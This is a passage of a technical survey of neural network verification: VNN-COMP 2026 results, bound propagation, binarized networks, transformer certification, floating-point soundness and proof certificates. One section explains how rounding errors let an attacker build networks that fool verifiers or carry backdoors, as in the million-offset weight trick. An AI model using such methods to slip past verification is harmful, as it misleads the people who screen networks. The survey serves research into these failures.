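Sampling fails when bad inputs are rare. If n random samples contain no bad input, the share of bad inputs is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so it takes about three billion samples to show that fewer than one input in a billion is bad. Suppose that 10 million of the 2⁹⁶ images with a Trojan trigger were bad, or about one in 10²². No feasible number of samples would be likely to include one, but about 18 XOR constraints would leave only a few dozen of the bad images. Baluta and colleagues found that the share of bad inputs had little effect on NPAQ's solving time.

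Counting is therefore worthwhile only if the input set is too large to enumerate, the bad inputs are too rare to sample and the network is small enough for a solver. It must also matter how many bad inputs there are. If the concern is an attacker who can search for rare failures, one counterexample is enough to show the network is vulnerable, and a solver can find one faster than a counter can count them all. The number matters more when errors occur by chance. For example, if each of the 100 bits in a sensor reading flips independently with the same small probability, all inputs with the same number of flips are equally likely. An engineer could then count the bad inputs at each number of flips, multiply the fraction that are bad by the probability of that many flips, and add the results to get the probability of failure around that reading.

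## Shared benchmarks comparing binarized and full-precision networks

Jia and Rinard had to compare their binarized networks with figures another group had measured on different hardware. The yearly VNN-COMP competition avoids this problem by giving every tool the same networks and properties on machines of equal cost. In 2026, three of its networks were binarized and the rest were full-precision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combined branch and bound with a refined form of bound propagation. This combination works much better for ReLU neurons than for sign neurons.

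### Linear bounds and branching

Plain bound propagation keeps only a fixed range for each neuron. The refined form stores limits that are linear expressions of the input. Take a full-precision network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(2x)

h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.2. This is true, because y is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays there. Plain bounds put h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so they allow y to reach 2. But y = 2 would require h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0 at the same time, which no x produces.

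For linear limits, the verifier first draws a straight line between the two ends of the ReLU curve. The sum 2x runs from −2 to 2, and the line gives h₁ ≤ x + 1. From below, h₂ is at least α(2x − 1) for any α between 0 and 1. Together, these limits give

y ≤ x + 1 − α(2x − 1)

The right side reaches 2 at x = 1 when α = 0, and 3 at x = −1 when α = 1. When α = 0.5, x cancels out and the limit is 1.5 everywhere. The verifier α-β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, uses gradients to search for good values of α, much as training uses them to search for good weights.

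A limit of 1.5 still doesn't prove the property, so the verifier branches on the sign of the first neuron's sum. If 2x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y is at most 0. If 2x is zero or more, h₁ is exactly 2x, and α = 1 gives y ≤ 2x − (2x − 1) = 1. Both limits are below 1.2, so the property holds. In a deep network, fixing the sign of a hidden neuron rarely restricts the input to such a simple range. α-β-CROWN therefore adds each such condition to the bound with an adjustable weight, the β in its name.

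The number of branches can still double with every neuron whose sign is uncertain. But computing the bounds is mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle many branches at once. Memory is also a limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that standard implementations must fit the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on a single processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split both across several processors, using techniques developed for training large models.

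A straight line approximates a ReLU curve well over a short range. If the sum lies between −2 and 2, the line is at most 1 above the true output, and between −0.02 and 0.02 it is at most 0.01 above. A sign neuron whose sum lies between −0.02 and 0.02 can still output either −1 or +1, so its bounds must include every value from −1 to +1. Shrinking the perturbation therefore tightens the bounds on every ReLU neuron, but it tightens those on a sign neuron only once the sum can no longer cross the threshold.

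### How the competition works

Teams propose benchmarks, each a set of queries with a time limit per query and usually at most six hours in total. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for running out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Speed does not affect the score as long as the tool meets the time limit.

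Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the organizers run the network on the claimed counterexample. If it is valid, the tool that claimed a proof loses points. A tool that claims a false proof therefore loses no points if no other tool finds a counterexample.

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP in 2025 and one withdrew. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT, a French tool, came third. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The benchmarks included image classifiers, aircraft controllers and sentence filters. α-β-CROWN came first in the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck, a new tool its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 2,279.

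The 2026 competition also measured how much branching adds. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, entered a deliberately simple tool that runs an adversarial attack and then computes linear bounds without branching. In the main track, it proved 544 properties, while α-β-CROWN proved 1,982. The gap was smaller for counterexamples, where the simple tool found 1,007 and α-β-CROWN found 1,182. These totals probably understate what linear bounds can do alone, because the designers of several benchmarks removed queries that such bounds could settle.

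A new file format for the 2026 competition can describe properties that involve several copies of a network, such as Kresse and colleagues' fairness queries on logic-gate networks. General-purpose tools now handle some of these properties too. In one benchmark, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties of aircraft controllers, and a fifth found counterexamples to 47.

### Traffic signs and a network eighty times larger

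The table gives α-β-CROWN's results on five of the image benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
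| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The details of the two benchmarks do not support the conclusion that full-precision networks are far easier to verify than binarized ones, although the first and fourth rows suggest it at first glance.

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan contributed the binarized networks, which sort German road signs into 43 classes. Two of the networks classify 96.5% and 95.3% of test images correctly and contain some real-valued parameters from batch normalization. The third has only binary parameters and an accuracy of 81.5%. For each network, they picked three images and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels. The tools had 480 seconds per query. α-β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one. No other tool settled any of the 45 queries.

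At least 36 of the 45 properties were therefore false, and no verifier could have proved them. The published list of running times seems to go through the images one at a time, with the perturbation growing from 1 to 15 levels. If so, α-β-CROWN found a counterexample for every image at 5 levels or more, never taking more than four seconds. At 3 levels, it found one for eight of the nine images. At 1 level, it found only one, after more than five minutes. A proof would then have been possible only for the other image at 3 levels and the other eight at 1 level, and the tools neither proved nor refuted those nine properties.

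Nobody entered a solver built for binarized networks, such as MiniSatCS, and it is hard to predict how one would have done. MiniSatCS had handled a slightly larger digit network in milliseconds, but that network had been trained to be easy to verify. Eraşcu and Postovan mention no training for robustness or easy verification in their description, so a specialized solver might have failed on these networks too.

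VGG-16, the network with 138 million parameters, is a standard classifier for ImageNet photographs. Its 18 properties allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α-β-CROWN proved 15 of them in 9 to 26 seconds each and needed about 18 minutes for each of the other three, which may be the ones that allow the most pixels to change. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

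A single-pixel property is a small problem even in a huge network. In an ordinary image file, one colour value has 256 settings, so running the network 256 times would cover every stored image that differs only in that value. The proofs also cover the real numbers in between, but these inputs still form only a short line segment. For the properties that perturb every value, Ladner and colleagues do not state how far each value may move, so it is hard to judge how strong the three slow proofs are.

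Parameter counts are also a poor guide to verification difficulty in the rest of the competition. One benchmark joins an image generator to a second network that judges its images. These combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α-β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet α-β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 queries unsettled. Another benchmark contains networks altered to have more neurons with uncertain signs, which makes them harder to verify even though they compute the same function as before.

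The residual networks in the table are a better comparison for the traffic-sign networks. They are only about two to four times as large as the smaller binarized ones, and the benchmark designers had removed the images for which simple linear bounds were enough. α-β-CROWN still proved well over half of the remaining queries. However, at least the 100-class networks were trained with such linear bounds, which tends to make a network easier to verify. The competition therefore cannot separate the effect of binarization from the effect of training. Separating them would require training both kinds of network with the same architecture and robustness goal, then running the best solver for each.

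### Certified accuracy from 2020 to 2026

Binarized and full-precision networks can be compared over a whole test set by their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six full-precision networks with recent methods and ran α-β-CROWN on each for all 10,000 test images. The table compares four of them with Jia and Rinard's best binarized networks and with the full-precision networks that had the highest certified accuracy in their 2020 comparison.

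| Network | Largest change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized, 2020 | 2/255 | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0 | 120 s |
| Full-precision, 2020 | 2/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 1.9% | 120 s |
| Full-precision, 2026 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 1,000 s |
| Full-precision, 2026, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 1,000 s |
| Binarized, 2020 | 8/255 | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0 | 120 s |
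| Full-precision, 2020 | 8/255 | 40.5% | 20.3% | 2.5% | 120 s |
| Full-precision, 2026 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 1,000 s |
| Full-precision, 2026, wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 1,000 s |

At 2/255, the best full-precision network is 35.5 percentage points ahead of the binarized one. About 15 of these points already separated the two kinds of network in 2020. The other 20 came from six years of progress on full-precision networks, and the table shows no corresponding progress on binarized networks. Part of the gap exists because the 2026 full-precision network classified more images correctly. Of the images each network classified correctly, the 2026 network was provably robust on 79% and the binarized network on 64%.

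Most of the progress probably comes from certified training, which uses bounds during training instead of only afterwards. In the two-neuron example, plain bounds allow y to reach 2 although it never exceeds 1. Training that penalizes the value 2 changes the weights until even plain bounds give a useful limit. Albarghouthi describes theorems that such networks always exist in principle, but constructing one in the way the proofs do is likely to take exponential effort. In practice, training only on the bounds makes networks less accurate, so Kaulen used a method called MTL-IBP, which minimizes a mixture:

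(1 − λ) · (error on an attacked image) + λ · (largest error that plain bounds allow)

With λ = 0, this is ordinary adversarial training. A larger λ makes the network easier to verify but usually lowers its accuracy somewhat. Jia and Rinard's training had no term for the bounds on the network's output. Combining their method with newer certified training might improve on the 2020 figure of 30.5%, so that figure should not count as an upper limit for binarized networks.

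The architectures differ too. Kaulen's networks use the seven-layer CNN-7 architecture. Jia and Rinard's large binarized network also has seven layers, but networks with the same number of layers can differ in width. The difference in time limits matters less for the binarized network, because none of its queries timed out, so a longer limit could not have added any proofs.

The time limit strongly affects the results for the full-precision networks. Wide networks were slightly more accurate, but the one for 2/255 had a lower certified accuracy than its narrower counterpart because more than twice as many of its queries timed out. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%, so the results do not establish which is more robust. Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming the main obstacle to further progress in certified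 training, since a more robust network is of little use if proving its robustness takes too much computation.

Binarized networks are still much faster to verify. At 0.175 seconds per image, checking the whole CIFAR-10 test set takes about half an hour. For the 2026 network with 66.0% certified accuracy, the 658 timeouts alone used more than a week of computing time. Kaulen chose the 60 competition queries to cover this range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out before. α-β-CROWN settled 38 of them, proving 27 and finding counterexamples to 11. The simple tool without branching also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing.

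### Proofs about transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add an operation that is hard to bound. Their attention layers mix information from different positions in the input, such as the words of a sentence or patches of an image. To compute how much one position contributes to another, these layers multiply together numbers that depend on the input, whereas a ReLU layer multiplies input-dependent numbers only by fixed weights.

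Zonotopes are a common way to handle this. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a zonotope by a centre and a table of generators. In practice, each value becomes a fixed number plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Suppose that q = 3 + e₁ and k = 2 − e₁. Their sum is exactly 5, because e₁ cancels out, while plain bounds give 3 to 7. Their product is

q · k = 6 − e₁ − e₁²

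The square is not linear, so the verifier replaces it with its range, 0 to 1, written as 0.5 + 0.5e₂ with a new unknown e₂. The product becomes 5.5 − e₁ − 0.5e₂, which lies between 4 and 7. The true range is 4 to 6.25, and plain bounds give 2 to 12. Each such step adds an unknown and loosens the bounds a little, and both effects build up from layer to layer. Albarghouthi notes that verifiers can save time by limiting the number of these unknowns, called generators, but lose precision.

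*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, one of the early verifiers for transformers. Plain zonotopes are a natural fit when each value may change within its own range, but not when a large change to one value reduces how much the others may change. The paper extended zonotopes to other measures of perturbation, including the sum of all changes.

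In the 2026 competition, the transformer benchmark was two small image classifiers for CIFAR-10. One has two layers and an accuracy of 59.8%, and the other has three layers and an accuracy of 62.2%. Both have three attention heads, the units that mix information within a layer. The α-β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, made the networks shallow and narrow and replaced the standard layer normalization with batch normalization. Each query allowed every pixel to change by 1/255 and had a 100-second time limit. α-β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63.

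A fifth tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 and took first place on this benchmark, but its proofs may not all be valid. The designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. They removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so if one of ACT's proofs was false, probably no competitor had a counterexample to show it. ACT's published running times were about one second per query, including many queries that the stronger tools could not settle in 100 seconds. It also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The 123 proofs from α-β-CROWN are a safer measure of what verifiers can do with these networks.

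Verification work on language models has so far concentrated on parts of the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes findings about what an attention head does on one input and tries to prove that they hold for all nearby inputs. One test examined the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, separately. The first layer's 480 queries came from five text samples, twelve heads and eight positions. At a perturbation of 0.005, the paper's zonotope-based method certified 85.4% of the queries of one type. Plain bounds certified 8.5%, and the linear bounds of CROWN, the method that α-β-CROWN builds on, certified 0.2%.

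The linear bounds had beaten the plain ones on smaller models, and the paper attributes the reversal to the multiplication in attention. Its version of plain bounds treats the product of the two weight tables as a single table, so the error from multiplying two perturbations grows only with the square of the perturbation.

The certified share of 85.4% is hard to reconcile with the attack results, because only 44.8% of the queries in the same test stayed stable under random sampling and adversarial attacks. No attack can succeed against a property that has been soundly proved, so the certified share cannot exceed the share that survives attacks. Either the two percentages measure different properties or some of the certificates are wrong. Even if all the certificates are correct, they describe how individual heads behave under small numerical changes and do not constrain what the whole model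 writes.

In September 2026, NeuralSAT's developers also published *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*, which Ladner and colleagues list as work related to NeuralSAT. An abstract domain is a type of enclosure for sets of values, such as an interval or a zonotope.

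## Rounding errors, verifier bugs and checkable certificates

A proof about a network applies to the running program only if the formula matches that program and the verifier worked correctly. For full-precision networks, rounding often makes the program differ from the formula.

### Sums that depend on order

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but not the next one. A program that adds from left to right therefore computes

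16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

because the addition rounds back down to 16,777,216. If the program subtracts before it adds 1, the result is 1.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses sums of this kind to show that a verifier can be right about the exact network but wrong about the deployed one. Careful verifiers round their lower limits down and their upper limits up, so that the exact result always lies between them. If such a verifier subtracts first in the sum above, both limits are 1. That is correct for real numbers, but a program that adds first outputs 0. Users often cannot control the order, because libraries split long sums across parallel processors and the order can change from run to run.

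An attacker can use rounding errors to build a backdoor. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed program still rounds.

### Counterexamples to proved networks

Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained two small robust classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. For each, they took 32 images that MIPVerify, a MILP-based verifier that is exact in theory, had declared robust. They dimmed each image until the verifier only just declared it robust, and used the verifier to find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the class. They then added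 random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, looking for one where rounding error changed the class.

Jia and Rinard repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution in the PyTorch library and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. They stress that leaving a small margin, such as verifying a network for changes of 0.1 but claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, guarantees nothing.

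The dimmed images lay at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so 82 in 320 is not an error rate for ordinary images. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a better idea of that rate. It tests a certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gap between two class scores can change as the input changes. If the gap is 2 and the constant is 5, a perturbation of size 0.3 can shrink the gap by at most 1.5, so the class cannot change.

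On three normally trained networks, Murray found no false certificate for any test image at the usual perturbation sizes. False certificates appeared only for specially constructed images and perturbations of about two millionths or less. The results were worse when an attacker could choose the weights. Murray added a million to every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in floating point, adding such a large number rounds away the small digits that decide the class. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, at least 24 of them wrongly. On CIFAR-10, a similar change produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total. Rounding is therefore a risk for anyone who uses a verifier to screen networks from an untrusted supplier,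 even if it rarely matters for their own networks.

Murray fixes this by keeping the Lipschitz constant and adding a separate limit on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the permitted range. The new certifier still takes milliseconds per image and loses few certificates, except on CIFAR-10. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program.

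### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the network's code, including its rounding. In October 2025, Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs with known correct verdicts. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

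One of the test programs computes SoftSign, an activation function defined as x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit floating point, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but SoftSign of about 15.000003 is 0.93749994. The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at 16, so adding 1 to the larger input rounds the denominator up enough to lower the result.

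ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not record enough detail to settle such questions. The C language also leaves the exact results of functions such as tanh to each math library. Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers explicit code for these functions, which brought only minor improvements.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Rounding also led the organizers of VNN-COMP to change their rules. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so opposite answers could both count as correct. Suppose the property is that an output stays below 1, and the output's true maximum is 0.99995. A verifier can prove this property, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input that produces 0.99995 would also pass as a counterexample.

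Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample can overturn other tools' proofs. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but no other tool loses points. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because the reference run also rounds its results.

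The table gives the number of incorrect answers, including counterexamples that were missing or invalid, among the main track's 3,373 queries.

| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α-β-CROWN | 1 |
| Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright, n2v | 0 |

These totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made the tool's counterexamples invalid, which probably explains much of its total. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 bad answers on the sentence-filter benchmark, where it lost all its points. The other eight were on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, where α-β-CROWN also made its only error.

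An unsound tool can still have a low error count. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs because no other tool had a counterexample to any of them.

### What integer arithmetic removes

A sum of +1s and −1s is the same in any order. This is true even in 32-bit floating point, because every partial sum is a whole number below 2²⁴ unless a neuron has more than 16 million inputs. The order can affect the sum if a chip adds in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits, which cannot represent every whole number above 256.

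Jia and Rinard point out that other networks can get the same benefit through coarse rounding. If every exact sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the computed sum is off by less than 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error.

Binarized networks usually still contain some real numbers, most often in batch normalization. Suppose a neuron multiplies its sum by 0.3, subtracts 3 and outputs 1 if the result is at least zero. A computer stores 0.3 as a slightly smaller number. Exact arithmetic with the stored number gives a result just below zero for a sum of 10, so a logical formula based on that arithmetic would set the threshold at 11. But the program rounds the product to exactly 3 and outputs 1, so it disagrees with the formula when the sum is 10. The deployed program can avoid this by comparing the sum with the same whole-number threshold as the formula.

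Integers can also overflow. A signed 8-bit integer holds values from −128 to 127, so a sum over 784 inputs may not fit. Manino and colleagues note that errors in converting between number types contributed to the loss of a $370 million rocket.

Other errors don't involve arithmetic. The proof starts from the network's input, so it does not cover the code that crops, scales or rounds a camera image. A compiler may mistranslate the program, and a faulty memory chip may flip a weight. The encoding can also be wrong, for example if the formula has "more than" where the program has "at least", and then the solver proves a statement about a different network. Running the program and the formula on the same random inputs would catch many such mistakes, but probably not one that affects only a few inputs.

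### Certificates for binarized networks

The solver can make mistakes as well, and a proof certificate protects against those. Yang and colleagues added a new kind of proof step to an existing certificate format for their solver, which handles neurons whole. A simplified version of their example uses the neuron from earlier sections, whose output y is true when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are true. The formula requires y to be false and adds three clauses:

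(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃)

A certificate that no solution exists could contain these steps:

1. ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃, from the neuron and ¬y.
2. x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, from the neuron and ¬y.
3. ¬x₃. If x₃ were true, steps 1 and 2 would make x₁ false and x₂ true, which violates the clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂.
4. ¬x₁, from step 3 and the clause ¬x₁ ∨ x₃.
5. ¬x₂, from step 4 and the clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂.
6. A contradiction, because the last clause requires one of the three variables to be true.

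Steps 3 to 6 use ordinary reasoning with clauses, which standard checkers can verify, but steps 1 and 2 need the new rule. To check step 1, the checker assumes the opposite, that x₁ and x₃ are both true. It counts two true literals, which is enough to reach the threshold and make y true. This contradicts ¬y. The checker only has to count, and the certificate does not have to encode the count as clauses.

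Yang and colleagues wrote the checker in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct. The checker's correctness proof covers the machine code that runs, so a bug in the solver or the compiler cannot make the checker accept a false certificate.

They tested the system on the 125 robustness queries in their benchmark that have no counterexample. The other 835 need no certificate, because running the network on the counterexample is enough to check it. Each tool had a 500-second limit.

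| Solver and checker | How they represent neurons | Solved | Solved and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL and cake_lpr | Clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat and VeriPB | Linear inequalities | 123 | 67 |
| Yang and colleagues' tools | Whole neurons | 125 | 124 |

The solver that used linear inequalities was nearly as successful as the new one, but its checker finished only about half the certificates. On queries that both systems completed, the new tools were 9 times faster at solving and checking combined than the tools that used clauses, and 18 times faster than those that used linear inequalities. The benchmark's networks are small, so the experiment does not show how large the certificates would be for networks of practical size.

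Yang and colleagues also found a bug in their own solver when they ran the benchmark queries through the certification system. When y is false, the solver restates the neuron's condition with every literal negated. In the example, "at most one of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ is true" becomes "at least two of ¬x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃ are true". The code negated the literals but did not update the records that determine which counter changes when a variable gets a value. If x₁ and x₃ then became true, the solver could count two true literals and treat the condition as met, although ¬x₁ and ¬x₃ are both false. According to Yang and colleagues, this bug would have been hard to find with conventional testing.

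### Certificates for full-precision networks

Full-precision verifiers can produce certificates too. The longest-running effort concerns Marabou, an SMT-based verifier whose certificates use the Farkas lemma. The lemma guarantees that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. For the earlier two-neuron ReLU network, whose output y never exceeds 1.2, a certificate would use the same two cases as the branching proof, x below 0 and x at least 0. When x is at least 0, adding the constraints y = 2x − h₂ and h₂ ≥ 2x − 1 gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.2. The certificate lists the weights for each case, and the checker only has to compute the weighted sums.

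*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that Marabou's original proof checker is part of Marabou itself, and argues that a checker should ideally have its own proof of correctness. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no fully verified checker existed for full-precision verifiers, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a certified checker for Marabou's proofs.

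Proof size is a practical problem because the verifier records many intermediate results that the final proof never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes them, shrinking proofs by an average of 37% to 82% and cutting checking time by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a certificate with two parts, one proving the property for a simplified network and the other proving that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. They describe this as work in progress. NeuralSAT's developers have published a method for generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition.

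Even a perfect certificate of this kind usually applies only to the network in exact arithmetic. It rules out mistakes by the verifier, but it would not have prevented the counterexamples Jia and Rinard found. A certificate for a binarized network also applies to the network as it actually runs, provided the program computes the same whole-number sums and thresholds as the formula.

That match between program and formula also needs a proof. One approach would be to define the network and prove its properties in the same formal language. *TorchLean* (2026) is a project to formalize neural networks in one such language, Lean. If the Lean definition also generated the program that runs, there would be no separate formula that might not match the program.

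## Safety properties that have been specified and proved

A certificate shows that a property follows from a formula, but people have to write the property. Some properties can be specified with just an example input and a distance, while others need a model of the network's environment.

| Kind of property | Statement | What people must write down |
|---|---|---|
| Near one input | If x is within δ of x₀, both get the same class | An example and a distance |
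| Over a region | If x is in X, then f(x) is in Y | Limits on inputs and outputs |
| Between two inputs | If x and x′ are related in one way, f(x) and f(x′) are related in another | Two relations |
| Between two networks | f(x) = g(x) for every x in X | A trusted reference g |
| Over time | No path from a permitted start reaches an unsafe state | The unsafe states and a model of how the state changes |

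Local robustness needs the least specification, because the network's own answer at x₀ serves as the requirement. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested it on a network that advises aircraft how to turn. At one of their five test points, a change of 0.05 on the network's input scale altered the advice, and they proved that no change of up to 0.025 would alter it. They expected robustness to vary from point to point, so people would have to choose an acceptable distance for each one. Such a proof also assumes that the answer at x₀ is right and that nearby inputs should get the same answer.

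### Ten rules for collision avoidance

The network in that test belongs to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had stored the best advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to replace the table. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

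Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, each a condition on the inputs and a requirement on the scores. Property 3, for example, applies when

- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
- its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost directly towards the aircraft, and
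- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.

In that case, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

| Property | Situation | Required advice | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear" not the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
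| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching | Not "clear" | 42 | All proved |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear" | 42 | All proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away | "Clear" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear" or weak left | 1 | Violated |
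| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away | "Clear" | 1 | Proved |

The violations of properties 2 and 8 had different causes. Katz and colleagues decided that the behaviour violating property 2 was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the plan was to retrain the network.

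Property 1 alone took about 110 hours of computing. In the 2026 competition, which checked the first four properties on all 45 networks, three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. According to Ladner and colleagues, the property held in 139 queries and failed in 47. The properties are defined only by inputs and outputs, so they also apply to any network that replaces the original. This allowed Lazarus and Kochenderfer to test a simplified version of property 10 on their binarized controllers.

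Even proving every property would provide little evidence that the network prevents collisions. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in less than a second, far too soon for a turn of three degrees per second to help. Proving this property would show that the network reacts to an obvious danger, but not that the aircraft miss each other.

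### Two inputs or two networks

A property that relates two inputs can be useful even when nobody knows the correct output for either. For example, some databases use a network to estimate how many records match a query, and a larger input should give a larger estimate, a property called monotonicity. α-β-CROWN proved all 194 queries in a 2026 benchmark that combines such properties with limits on the network's error. Kresse and colleagues' fairness and global robustness properties for logic-gate networks also relate two inputs.

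Checking equivalence requires a reference network that people already trust, such as the original version of a compressed network. Narodytska and colleagues also suggest checking whether tampering has changed a network's answers, and whether the order of preprocessing steps, such as blurring and rotating an image, can affect its answers.

Exact equality is often too strict, so a benchmark for aircraft taxiing allows a margin. A controller f steers the aircraft along a taxiway, and a simpler linear model approximates it in each region of the input space. The property is

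Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u

where Ax + b is the linear model and l and u are the limits of the allowed error. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. Such a proof transfers trust from one object to another. If the reference has a dangerous flaw, so may the copy.

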